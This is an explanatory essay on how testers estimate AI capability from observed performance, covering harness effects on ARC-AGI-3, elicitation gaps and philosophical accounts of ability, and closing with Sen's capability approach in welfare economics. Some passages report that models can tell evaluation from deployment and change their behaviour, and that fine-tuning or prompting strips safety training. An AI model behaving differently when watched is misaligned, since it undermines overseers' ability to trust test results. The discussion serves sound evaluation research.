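# Estimating what an AI system could do from what it has been seen to do

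## What separates what a model did from what it could do?

In a capability evaluation, testers give an AI system a set of tasks, score the results and draw conclusions about what it can do. The scores record only the system's observed performance, meaning its outputs under the conditions the testers chose. People who decide whether to release a system, or how to use it, need to know its capability, which is what it would succeed at under a stated range of conditions, whether or not anyone has seen it do so. Observed performance and capability can differ greatly, and much of the technical work on evaluation consists of attempts to reduce or estimate the difference.

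Most of these systems run on a language model, a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The input text is called the prompt. The output depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, then adjust it with methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more common. Before each reply, many recent models also produce reasoning that the user does not see.

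### One model, two scores

In September 2026 ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation that builds tests for AI systems, ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games played on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

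These percentages reflect how many actions a model takes as well as which levels it completes, so they are not the share of games won. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) bases the score for a completed level on the square of *h*/*a*, where *h* is a human baseline for the number of actions and *a* is the number the model took. It caps the credit for using fewer actions than the baseline. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1% for that level. A level it does not complete scores zero, and later levels count more than early ones.

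The two set-ups differed in their harness. A harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that passes a model each task, supplies any tools and controls how much of the earlier steps the model still receives. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the only things it carries over from turn to turn are the notes that the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for managing long tasks. It preserves the model's private reasoning between turns, and when the record grows too long, it uses compaction, which condenses the older part.

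ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which govern how much private reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different rows, but the gap is similar when both harnesses are compared at maximum effort, with 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter one. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored far higher in the Provider Adapter harness than its best result in the Standard one. Small differences within a column are unreliable because ARC Prize's policy is to test with a single run rather than average several. The gap between the columns appears in every row and is much too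 large to be explained by variation between runs.

OpenAI had already offered an explanation for gaps of this kind in July 2026, when *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* examined the play of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra support the same conclusion.

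Each of Astra's two scores depends on both the system and the setup it ran in, so it would be a mistake to ask which one is its real capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates a tested system's identity (its name, version, parameters and any fine-tuning) from its operational context, such as the interface, settings, tools and token budget. Astra's identity stayed the same across the two harnesses, but its operational context changed. The term "test condition" covers everything that testers hold fixed besides the task itself: the prompt, tools, computing budget, number of attempts and version of the model.

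ARC Prize uses two of its harnesses to answer different questions. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under one minimal interface. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the context management its maker built for it, which is closer to what a paying customer would get. In a third harness, Astra could write and run code, and it built map readers, search programs and planners for individual games. ARC Prize advises readers to treat these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

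Comparing scores from different test conditions can misstate how much a model has improved. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's benchmark score as 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced how that figure then circulated beside GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The news site admitted that it had printed the comparison itself. The benchmark does support a very large gain, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra when both use the Standard harness.

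### Getting more out of a model

Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring a system's measured performance closer to the most it can do. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the common techniques: prompts that encourage the model to break a task into parts, access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and picking the best, scaffolds that guide the model to refine its work repeatedly, and groups of model instances that criticise one another. Their benefit varies with the model and the task. AISI calls the work "part science, part craft" and acknowledges that methods often transfer poorly.

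Developers usually train a model to decline dangerous requests before they release it. If the model then declines a question about weapons, the refusal doesn't show whether it could have answered. Testers therefore prefer to use a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training to refuse. They can use the same version to test many different abilities.

The elicitation gap is the difference between a system's measured performance and its performance under the best elicitation in a stated range of conditions. The *Autonomy evals guide* from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, already included guidance on such gaps in 2024. For Astra, if the range is the twelve combinations in the table, the gap for the Standard run at maximum effort is 99.9 − 62.7, or 37.2 percentage points. If ARC Prize had run only the Standard harness, the gap would have been just as large,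 but nobody could have calculated it from the results. This is true of most tests, because the testers do not know what the best elicitation is. They can compute the gap only over conditions that someone has tried, and an untried condition may produce a higher score.

### Why a success and a failure weigh differently

A model has a capability if it succeeds somewhere in a range of conditions, so denying the capability means claiming that it fails everywhere in that range. Philosophers have proposed stricter accounts, on which a single success may not be enough. One genuine success shows that the model can succeed under the condition tested, but one failure shows only that this attempt failed under that condition.

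The ARC Prize Foundation tested Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, with and without a harness that researchers had crafted by hand. On a variant of one game, the model scored 0.0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. The first score alone might have suggested that the model could not make sense of the grid, but the second ruled that out. On another game, the model scored 0.0% both with and without the harness. Perhaps the game was beyond the model, or perhaps it needed a different harness. Two failures are stronger evidence of inability than one, especially when the second follows a serious attempt to help, but they do not settle which explanation is right.

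Even a simple cut-off can make a model fail a level it could have solved. To limit costs, the foundation ends a model's attempt at a level after five times the median number of human actions. A model that would have found the solution a few moves later gets the same zero as one that would never have found it. This hardly affects the score, since so slow a solution would earn about 4%, but it matters a good deal when judging whether the model could solve the level at all.

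Success is evidence of ability only if it is genuine. The foundation demonstrated this by publishing a harness that replays recorded human moves and so scores 100% on all the public games without solving any of them. Subtler leaks come from training data. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on an earlier benchmark in the series, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number code for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that such tasks were well represented in the training data. This weakens the case that the model was reasoning about something new, though it doesn't show that the model had seen the answers.

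A system may also exploit a flaw in the game or in the scoring, which is one reason the foundation caps the credit for a level. It may also win by luck. On the first level of one game, a player who moves at random wins once in 355 tries. Such a win shows that the level can be won but gives almost no information about the model. Successes therefore need inspection too. Testers can complete that inspection by reading the record of the run to see how the model succeeded, but no record shows what would have happened under a condition that nobody tried.

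This lopsidedness matters because of what developers have promised. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, described the "if-then commitment" in a call for research proposals: a developer agrees in advance to take some step, such as pausing training or tightening security, if its systems reach a certain level of capability. The commitment depends on what a system can do, but the evidence is how it has performed. Passing a well-made test of a dangerous ability shows that the condition has been met, but if the model fails, the developer must argue that it lacks the ability, and Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, point out that confidence in such an absence rests on several assumptions. Testers often cannot test the dangerous act itself, so they look for precursor abilities that should appear earlier and stop the work if they find them. This works only if the precursor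 appears long enough before the danger for somebody to notice it.

### Three ways in which conditions go untested

Users may try harder than the testers did, because they have more time in total, a wider variety of ideas and, in some cases, strong motives. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, suggests checking for this by comparing the testers' labour and skill with the users'. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors who attack the model before release is probably more capable than a lone terrorist. A decision to release therefore depends on how much effort went into elicitation relative to the users who will have access. Better scaffolds and prompting methods keep appearing and can make the comparison out of date, so developers need to repeat the test.

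The inputs a model gets in ordinary use may differ from those in its tests, even if nobody is trying to get anything special out of it. Redwood Research treats this as a separate problem, in which something in ordinary use "unlocks" behaviour that the test inputs did not. More skilled testers won't solve this if they keep using the same kind of input. The problem is worse when a model can recognise a test. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the report's press release as carried by the news agency AAP, warns that some models can now distinguish evaluation from deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. Good results before release are then weaker evidence about behaviour afterwards, so a developer has reason to make its tests resemble real use and to keep monitoring the model after release.

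Finally, someone may modify the model. Open Philanthropy distinguishes improvements that change a model's weights, such as fine-tuning, from those that change only how people use it, such as prompts and scaffolds. Outsiders can change the prompts and scaffolds of any model they can access. To change its weights, they need either the weights themselves, which may have been published or stolen, or a fine-tuning service that the developer offers. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can often remove its refusals with little effort, so a test in which the model mostly refused gives almost no evidence of what it could do after fine-tuning.

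How a model is released determines the range of conditions its evaluation has to cover. If the model stays on the developer's servers, Redwood Research proposes repeating the evaluation at intervals, so that the developer can notice a dangerous improvement and respond. If the weights are published, people can apply any later advance in fine-tuning to them, and Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a test team to stand in for the whole machine-learning research community. The developer can still repeat its tests after publishing the weights, but it cannot recall the copies.

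## What does it mean for a model to be able to do something?

So far, a model has counted as having a capability if it succeeds somewhere in a stated range of conditions. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, think most people who test models hold a version of this view that also requires the model to succeed reliably across many questions. They argue that even this version credits models with capabilities they lack. Suppose a prompt tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model correctly replies 57, and it would be perfectly reliable on any list of sums that come to 57, but nobody would conclude from this that it can add.

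Real tests have gone wrong in the same way. Harding and Sharadin cite work by McCoy and colleagues on BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. It did so largely by using crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. When McCoy's team wrote examples on which these rules gave wrong answers, its score fell.

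### Succeeding when it tries

Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis, an old account of human ability on which a person can do something if she would succeed by trying. In their version, a model has the capability to do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries.

A model tries to do X, in the sense used here, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at X. This implies nothing about a mind or a will. To check for it, testers can make one change to the input that matters for X, which should change the output, and another that doesn't matter, which should not. If a model is adding 23 and 34, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, while replacing "plus" with "and" should not. The model instructed to say 57 fails the first check. A model that has picked 57 at random will probably fail the second, since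 it is likely to pick another number when the wording changes. Trying doesn't require success, since a model that adds badly can pass both checks and still get the sum wrong.

Harding and Sharadin offer this as one way of applying their definition and admit it has limits. In translation, almost any change to the input matters, so testers may have no irrelevant details to change. The checks also can't distinguish two abilities that would produce the same output for every input, so researchers would have to examine the model's internal computation to tell them apart.

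Harding and Sharadin count only a language model's core function as the model. This function takes a list of tokens and gives a score to every possible next token. They treat everything around it as a background condition, including the prompt, the rule for choosing a token from the scores, the method of splitting text into tokens, and any content filter. They regard this boundary as largely a convention. If testers hold some software fixed in every evaluation, it makes sense to count it as part of the model.

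On this account, testers should pose many questions under several sets of conditions, discard every output that was not an attempt, and look at the success rate among the rest. The model has the capability if that rate is high under at least one set. A refusal drops out, so it doesn't count against the model, and a memorised answer drops out, so it doesn't count in the model's favour. If only successes that come from trying count, the overall success rate is a product:

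P(success) = P(try) × P(success | try)

Suppose two models each answer nine of 100 dangerous requests correctly. The first attempts ten and refuses the rest, while the second attempts all 100. Both score 9%, but the first succeeds on 90% of its attempts and the second on only 9%. The first is more worrying, although ten attempts is a small sample and it may have attempted only the easy requests. Harding and Sharadin warn against strong claims about a model that attempts only a narrow range of questions.

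The product also helps sort elicitation methods. Few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples before the question, works partly by making the model attempt the intended task. Chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out its reasoning, raises the chance that an attempt succeeds. Safety training mostly lowers the chance of an attempt. Harding and Sharadin doubt that it removes the ability, since a little further training undoes the safety training and the right prompt can get around it.

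One proposal is to compare what two models can do by testing each under the conditions that suit it best. By that rule, a model that works poorly with ARC Prize's Standard harness may be able to do more than its score there suggests.

### Competence behind performance

This advice rests on the distinction between competence and performance, which Noam Chomsky drew for language in 1965. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) summarises the usual definition of competence as the internal knowledge that underlies a capacity. Performance is the observable behaviour of a system that exercises that capacity. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applied the distinction to machines that make strange, unhuman mistakes. These mistakes may reflect a deep difference in underlying capacities, or they may be superficial.

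Harding and Sharadin give an example from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of grid puzzles. When Mirchandani and colleagues changed how the puzzles were split into tokens, language models performed significantly better, so the usual way of splitting the text had hidden some of what the models could do.

The distinction is easy to abuse, because a model's admirers can attribute any failure to a performance limit. The claim had support in the puzzle case, since scores rose when the researchers removed the supposed obstacle. Without such a result, the claim that a model has a hidden competence is only a hypothesis.

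### Capabilities and propensities as dispositions

Finding one condition under which a model succeeds does not show under which other conditions it would succeed. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) want to measure how a model's behaviour varies across the full range of circumstances. They treat a capability as a disposition, a stable property defined by what would happen under certain conditions. Fragility is the standard example. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something struck it hard enough, even if nothing ever does.

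They write the quantity to be measured as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given features π of the situation and properties θ of the system. For a capability, the relevant features are the demands of the task. For a propensity, they are incentives, meaning whatever makes the system more or less inclined to act. Measuring either one takes three steps, which Voudouris and colleagues illustrate with arithmetic:

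1. Form a hypothesis about which features cause success or failure. For arithmetic, these might be the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying.
2. Measure those features independently of the system's results. If "difficult" just means "the model fails it", difficulty cannot explain the failure.
3. Hold the system fixed, vary the features, and record how the probability of a correct answer changes.

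From the resulting curve or surface, a tester might report the largest number of steps at which the model still nearly always succeeds. An average score doesn't provide this information. Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark score of 62.5% to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping in eight crude indicators, including a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand. Five of the eight react, so the temperature is recorded as 62.5%. This number tends to rise with the heat of the tea, but it also depends on which indicators were used. They raise a similar objection to statistical models that infer difficulty from scores alone.

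Their own proposal is still a plan for research. The arithmetic example is a sketch without data, and they concede that nobody yet knows which features make mathematical problems hard for language models. They answer that early thermometry made progress even with false theories of heat, because researchers stated their assumptions and could correct them. That is a fair reason to start, but until somebody has tested a hypothesis about which features matter, a curve plotted against the wrong ones could mislead as badly as an average.

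Testers measure a propensity by following the same steps with different features. Voudouris and colleagues suggest recording whether a system gives prohibited instructions under different moral justifications from the user, levels of apparent urgency, and signs of monitoring. (They call this a propensity for honesty, though compliance seems a better word.) Capability and propensity are independent in principle, so a model may be able to write malware but almost never do it. A low rate of harmful behaviour in ordinary use is therefore evidence about propensity, but only weak evidence about capability.

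More capability normally makes success more likely, but a propensity, or tendency, can be too strong as well as too weak. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes a statistical model in which each task has an interval of suitable propensity. If nothing else matters for the task, a system should succeed when its propensity falls inside the interval and fail when it falls outside. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that predictions of performance improve when they include propensities as well as capabilities, so forecasters have reason to measure both.

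### A model that never tries

Philosophers largely abandoned the conditional analysis of human ability around 1970. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, traces its decline to a case from Keith Lehrer. Larry has a pathological aversion to red sweets that makes him unable to try to take one from the bowl in front of him. The analysis implies that he can take one, because he would succeed if he tried, but it seems clear that he can't.

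Harding and Sharadin describe a parallel case for a model, in which safety training is so effective that no prompt gets the model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but the natural conclusion is that the training has removed the ability. Their test procedure can't settle the question, because it would discard every output and leave nothing to judge.

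They reply first that, with such a thin notion of trying, "if it tried, it would succeed" may be neither definitely true nor definitely false of such a model. Second, they borrow a repair from Mandelkern and colleagues, which requires that some action be practically available to the agent and that trying *that* action would lead to the result. For a language model, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. The perfectly trained model would then lack the ability, because it would almost never produce the relevant text. Kittle, however, argues that the repair does not avoid Lehrer's objection even for people.

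Roderick Chisholm responded by adding a requirement that nothing makes it impossible for the agent to try. For a model, the equivalent would be that at least one permitted condition gets it to try. This seems the more useful repair for evaluation, because it makes explicit that the answer depends on what is permitted. If users can change only the prompt, the perfectly trained model cannot produce hate speech. If they can also fine-tune it, a little training might get it to try again, and testers would then have to find out whether it succeeds.

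### Abilities behind a mask

In other cases the model does try, but something outside it prevents it from succeeding. Kittle discusses Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair while a child drowns. Ben has the general ability to swim but lacks the specific ability to swim here and now. Philosophers say the ropes mask his ability.

A content filter can mask a model's ability in the same way. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that catches every harmful output before the user sees it. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs, but neither the model as deployed nor the combined system of model and filter has that ability. Voudouris and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking what is being tested. A glass in a protective box is still fragile, and a tester who wants to know about the glass shouldn't measure the glass and box together. They add that shaking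 the box hard enough may still break the glass.

Which of the two to test depends on who will hold the weights, because whoever has them can simply leave the filter off.

### How much help is too much?

Each of these replies allows some conditions and excludes others. If nothing is excluded, capability claims become trivial. For example, if unlimited training were allowed, a network with random weights would count as "able" to do anything a network of its design could learn. If models were flexible enough, every model would count as able to do everything, and the word would no longer distinguish a trained model from an untrained one.

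Harding and Sharadin avoid this by treating a fine-tuned model as a new model with its own abilities. But they accept that fine-tuning differs from training only in degree, and that it can be evidence about the original model. If a model learns a task with very little computation compared with its original training, this is an indirect sign that it already had the ability. They suggest that the computation needed might even measure how hard the ability is to bring out. A tester following this suggestion would set a training budget and report it with the result.

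Unlimited attempts cause the same problem. Harding and Sharadin describe an imaginary model, UNIFORM, that ignores its input and picks every token at random. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, it will produce a given ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. With enough attempts and somebody to pick out the right one, UNIFORM "can" answer any question that has a short answer. The requirement to try excludes UNIFORM, because its output doesn't respond to the question. It also excludes a model that merely repeats an answer from its prompt. The requirement does less to limit tools, since a scaffold might contain a program that does the whole task once the model passes the question along.

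The claim "This model can find security flaws" is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks, the success rate, the permitted test conditions and the amount of further training allowed. Two testers who disagree about whether a model can do something may simply be assuming different test conditions or amounts of further training.

### Capability as performance on stated tasks

A sceptic can ask what talk of abilities and trying adds to a claim that already names its tasks and conditions. On the rival view, a capability is just performance over a stated family of tasks, an idea that also has a formal version. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, takes the related position that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales people choose.

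The rival view has advantages. Testers don't have to judge whether a model was trying, and two testers who agree on the tasks can settle a dispute by running them. The view can also handle the model that always says 57, since adding other sums to the family of tasks lowers its score. Unseen questions similarly lower the score of a model that has memorised answers.

Refusals are harder for the rival view to handle. A model that refuses every request scores zero, so on this view it has no capability unless the family also includes conditions under which it doesn't refuse. A defender of the view can include such conditions, but nobody will have tried some of them, and the defender then has to infer the capability from the scores, much as Harding and Sharadin do. The two sides end up fairly close, and the rival view's lasting contribution is the requirement to state the family of conditions.

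Even with the tasks settled, evaluators still have to decide how to turn answers into a measure of capability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argue that every evaluation already relies on a theory of capability, usually an unstated one. Reporting an average score amounts to adopting classical test theory, which treats an observed score as a true score plus random error that averages out to zero. Language models violate that assumption, because their errors shift systematically with features such as wording. Jo and Wilson add a term for this:

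observed score = true score + effect of wording + random error

Most benchmarks word each question in only one way, so we cannot separate the first two terms on the right. Asking a question a thousand times in the same words would reduce only the random error.

To see how much wording matters, Jo and Wilson gave seven small open models eight tasks, such as spotting sarcasm or choosing the word that rhymes. They compared answers to each question's original wording with answers to 20 rewordings. Average accuracy shifted by up to 15 percentage points, up or down depending on the model and task. On a task about judging causes, the smaller of two Gemma models beat the larger under the original wording but lost to it under the rewordings. That task has only 146 questions, so the reversal may be partly due to chance. Shifts were generally smaller in a preliminary check on two stronger models, GPT-4.1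 and GPT-4.1 mini, ranging from roughly 0 to 8 points on one task and somewhat more on another. Both models are now old, and the result doesn't show how large the effect is in current ones.

Jo and Wilson also analysed the seven models' answers under four theories of capability. Averages and item response theory, which accounts for each question's difficulty, generally ranked the models similarly, but their estimates of a model's ability could still differ. One Qwen model was equally accurate on two tasks, but item response theory gave it a lower ability estimate on the task with easier questions.

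The choice of theory mattered more for claims about particular skills. One analysis assumed that recommending a film requires social reasoning, so poor recommendations lowered a model's estimated social reasoning. Another added world knowledge as a separate skill, attributed much of the failure to a lack of it, and gave much higher estimates of social reasoning. Both analyses used the same answers and differed only in the evaluators' assumption about what the task requires.

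Defenders of simple benchmarks reply that an average is easy to compute and communicate, and good enough to guide engineering. Jo and Wilson accept that use, but object when people base claims about scientific progress on the average without stating its assumptions. Unlike Voudouris and colleagues, who think a measurement needs a causal account of what makes tasks hard, they think no single theory is best for every purpose. They ask evaluators to publish a card with each result that states what a higher score is supposed to mean, which sources of variation the evaluators averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusion holds under another plausible theory.

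## How does welfare economics distinguish what people achieve from what they could achieve?

Welfare economists, who judge policies by how people fare, face the same problem as people who evaluate AI systems. They can record the life a person leads, but they often care about the other lives that were open to her. They have a formal language for this difference, and most of it goes back to Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher who won the 1998 Nobel Prize in Economics.

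### Fasting and starving

In *The Standard of Living*, two lectures given in 1985, Sen compares two people who are equally undernourished. One is too poor to get food, and the other could eat but chooses not to for religious reasons. An economist who recorded only their nourishment would rate them the same, although the poor person seems clearly worse off because only the other could have eaten.

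Sen uses "functioning" to mean something a person actually is or does, such as being well nourished, cycling to work or having friends to stay. A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings that she could achieve. It contains combinations because one functioning may use up resources required for another, so a person who could achieve either may be unable to achieve both. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving for lack of food are both undernourished, but only the first person's capability set includes being well nourished.

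What people own and how content they are would be simpler to measure, but both can be poor guides to what people could achieve. Sen's *Freedom of Choice* (1987) gives the case of two people who own identical bicycles but are not equally able to get about, because one has a disability that prevents her from riding. Someone who is poor, ill and overworked may still be content, having learnt to be satisfied with very little. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* combines the two points in the example of a person without legs, who might be delighted with her bicycle but would still lack transport.

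### From goods to capability sets

Sen's book *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) gives the route from goods to capability sets in symbols. For a person *i*, it has five steps:

1. The person has a bundle of goods, *x*.
2. Goods have characteristics, *c*(*x*). Bread supplies energy, for example, and a bicycle is a means of transport. The function *c* is the same for everyone.
3. The person can use these characteristics in various ways. Each way is a function *f*, and the set *F*ᵢ contains all the ways open to person *i*.
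4. One way of using the goods produces one combination of functionings, *b* = *f*(*c*(*x*)).
5. The combinations she could reach from this bundle are *P*ᵢ(*x*) = {*f*(*c*(*x*)) : *f* ∈ *F*ᵢ}.

People can usually choose their goods as well as how to use them. If *X*ᵢ contains every bundle that person *i* could obtain, her full capability set is

*Q*ᵢ(*X*ᵢ) = {*f*(*c*(*x*)) : *f* ∈ *F*ᵢ and *x* ∈ *X*ᵢ}.

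Two people can therefore have unequal capability sets even when they can obtain exactly the same goods, because *F*ᵢ differs from person to person.

Suppose Ann and Ben each receive ten loaves of bread a week and can get no other food. Each loaf supplies 2,000 calories. Ann needs 12,000 calories a week to be well nourished, or six loaves. Ben has a larger body and a higher metabolic rate, and needs 18,000, or nine loaves. Hosting a guest for the weekend takes two loaves. If the only functionings that matter are being well nourished and having guests, Ann's and Ben's capability sets are as follows.

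| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Guests possible while well nourished | 0, 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Guests possible while undernourished | 0 to 5 | 0 to 5 |
| Combinations in the set | 9 | 7 |

Both people have the same goods, with the same characteristics. But after feeding himself properly, Ben has one loaf left, which is not enough for a guest, while Ann has four. If both spend the week well fed and alone, an observer sees the same functionings and cannot tell that Ann could have had company. Three more loaves would let Ben do everything Ann can.

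Economists use the term "conversion factor" for anything that governs how well a person turns goods into functionings, such as Ben's body in the example. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists surroundings, such as a climate that makes heating expensive, and social conditions, such as the provision of schools. Custom matters too. Adam Smith observed that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on her society. Sen uses this to explain why poverty can look relative when measured in income but absolute when measured in capabilities. Someone in a rich country may need more money than someone in a poor one to achieve the same thing, such as following other people's conversations.

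### Valuing a set by a single member

Ann's set is easy to rank above Ben's because it contains every combination in his and two more. In most pairs of sets, neither contains the other. If Ben received twelve loaves, for example, he could host six guests while going hungry, which Ann could not, but he still couldn't host two while well fed, as she can. Economists need another way to compare sets like these.

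Sen uses the term "elementary evaluation" for valuing a set of options by just one of them, either the one the person chose or the best one available. He points out that economists using standard theory value a consumer's budget set, which contains every bundle of goods she can afford, only by the bundle she picks. By that measure, she would be just as well off if all the other bundles became unavailable.

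A set of options can be valued by its best member if options matter only for what they lead to and the person's preferences are settled and known. The best option then determines how well she can do. To value the set by the option she chose, an economist must also assume that she chose the best one for herself. That can be false even when she has made no mistake. Sen calls it "commitment" when someone acts for a cause or another person in a way that lowers her own well-being overall. If Ann goes hungry to take in five guests because she thinks it her duty, the option she chose is a poor guide to how well she could have lived, and the best option in her set is a better one.

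More fundamentally, Sen disagrees with the assumption that options matter only for what they lead to. He imagines choosing A from four styles of life, A, B, C and D, after which the other three become unavailable. He accepts that one might call his standard of living unchanged, since he would have chosen A anyway, but thinks it "not absurd" to say that he has lost something.

A defender of elementary evaluation can argue that a freedom a person would never have used is worth nothing to her. Sen replies that how much freedom she has is a separate question from how much that freedom contributes to her well-being, though economists often treat the two as one. Her freedom can shrink even if her choice stays the same. The defender can accept this and still deny that the loss made her worse off. The remaining disagreement is about whether having a choice is valuable in itself, which the formal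 framework cannot settle.

### Counting the options

If freedom is valuable apart from its results, economists need a way to say how much of it a set provides. The simplest is to count. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three plausible-looking axioms leave no alternative. They were ranking opportunity sets, meaning sets of options of any kind, so their result covers capability sets as well as careers or brands of soap. In words, the axioms are:

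1. Any two sets that contain only one option each offer equal freedom.
2. A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. If two sets both gain the same new option, or both lose an option they share, their ranking relative to each other does not change.

They also assume the ranking is transitive, meaning that if one set offers at least as much freedom as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, then the first offers at least as much as the third.

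To prove this, take four options, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. By axiom 1, {*a*} ties with {*b*}, so by axiom 3, {*a*, *c*} ties with {*b*, *c*}. Similarly, {*c*} ties with {*d*}, so {*b*, *c*} ties with {*b*, *d*}. Therefore {*a*, *c*} ties with {*b*, *d*}, although they share no options. Swapping one option at a time like this shows that any two sets of the same size tie.

Next, {*a*, *b*} offers more freedom than {*a*} by axiom 2. Adding *c* to both shows that {*a*, *b*, *c*} offers more freedom than {*a*, *c*}, and in general one more option adds freedom. If we remove options from any large set until it is the same size as a smaller one, the trimmed set offers the same freedom as the smaller set but less than the full set. The large set therefore offers more freedom than the smaller one.

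Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the resulting rule naive. One objection is that it gives trivial options as much weight as important ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts buying a tenth brand of washing powder with voting in a democratic election, which the rule treats as equal additions. It also mentions Sen's example of eradicating malaria. People in the area gain no extra option, because they can no longer live among malaria, but the lives open to them are much better. The rule has the same fault in Ben's case. Six of his seven combinations leave him hungry, but the rule ranks him above a person who could live in only one way, well fed and with two guests.

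Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms in turn to find which one forces counting. If axiom 2 required only that an extra option never reduce freedom, the only rankings allowed would be counting and a useless one on which all sets tie. If axiom 3 also applied only to adding options and not to removing them, every ranking allowed would count options up to some ceiling and ignore any beyond it. Axiom 1 is therefore the one that forces counting, because it rules out any role for the quality of an option. Sen rejects this axiom for at least one important sense of freedom. If *x* is better than *y*, he thinks a person whose only option is *x* has more freedom than one whose only option is *y*, since the first person has what she would have chosen from the two.

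Axiom 3 also has a weakness. One person's only possible job might be dull, and another's slightly less dull. If both then receive an offer of a far better job, it seems reasonable to say that they now have equal freedom, because neither would still consider the old job, but the axiom rules this out. Foster regards the half of the axiom about removing options as the questionable one.

One way to fix this, which Foster also considers, is to give each option a weight and add up the weights, so that the vote could count for much more than the washing powder. But each option would still add the same amount whatever else was in the set, so a tenth brand of washing powder would add as much as it would if it were the only one in the shop. To avoid this, economists need to say what makes an additional option useful to someone who already has others.

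### Options for a person who may change her mind

One answer, which David Kreps gave in 1979, is that a larger set of options is a form of insurance, because people often don't know what they will want when they have to choose. In his work on this "preference for flexibility", he calculates a set's value by finding the best option for each set of preferences the person might later have, then adding up the values of those options.

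Foster explains the idea with Jill, a graduate who is unsure whether to teach or become a civil engineer. Suppose that she could also become an accountant, that she thinks a state of mind favoring teaching and one favoring engineering are equally likely, and that the careers would be worth these amounts to her.

| | If she turns out to prefer teaching | If she turns out to prefer engineering |
|---|---|---|
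| Teaching | 10 | 2 |
| Civil engineering | 2 | 10 |
| Accountancy | 7 | 7 |

The value of a set *A* is then

*V*(*A*) = ½ × (best value in *A* in the first state) + ½ × (best value in *A* in the second state).

If Jill has to commit now, she should choose accountancy, which is worth 7 on average, while teaching and engineering are worth 6 each. If she can wait, the set {teaching, engineering} is worth 10, because she will take whichever she turns out to prefer. Adding accountancy to that set doesn't raise its value, since she would not choose it in either state, but adding it to teaching alone raises the value from 6 to 8.5.

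The method therefore avoids both faults of counting. An option adds value only if it would be the best available in some state, so poor options add nothing and a near-duplicate adds very little. How much a good option adds depends on what else is in the set. The method also differs from elementary evaluation, because no single career accounts for the value of {teaching, engineering}. The career that would be best if Jill had to commit now is not in that set.

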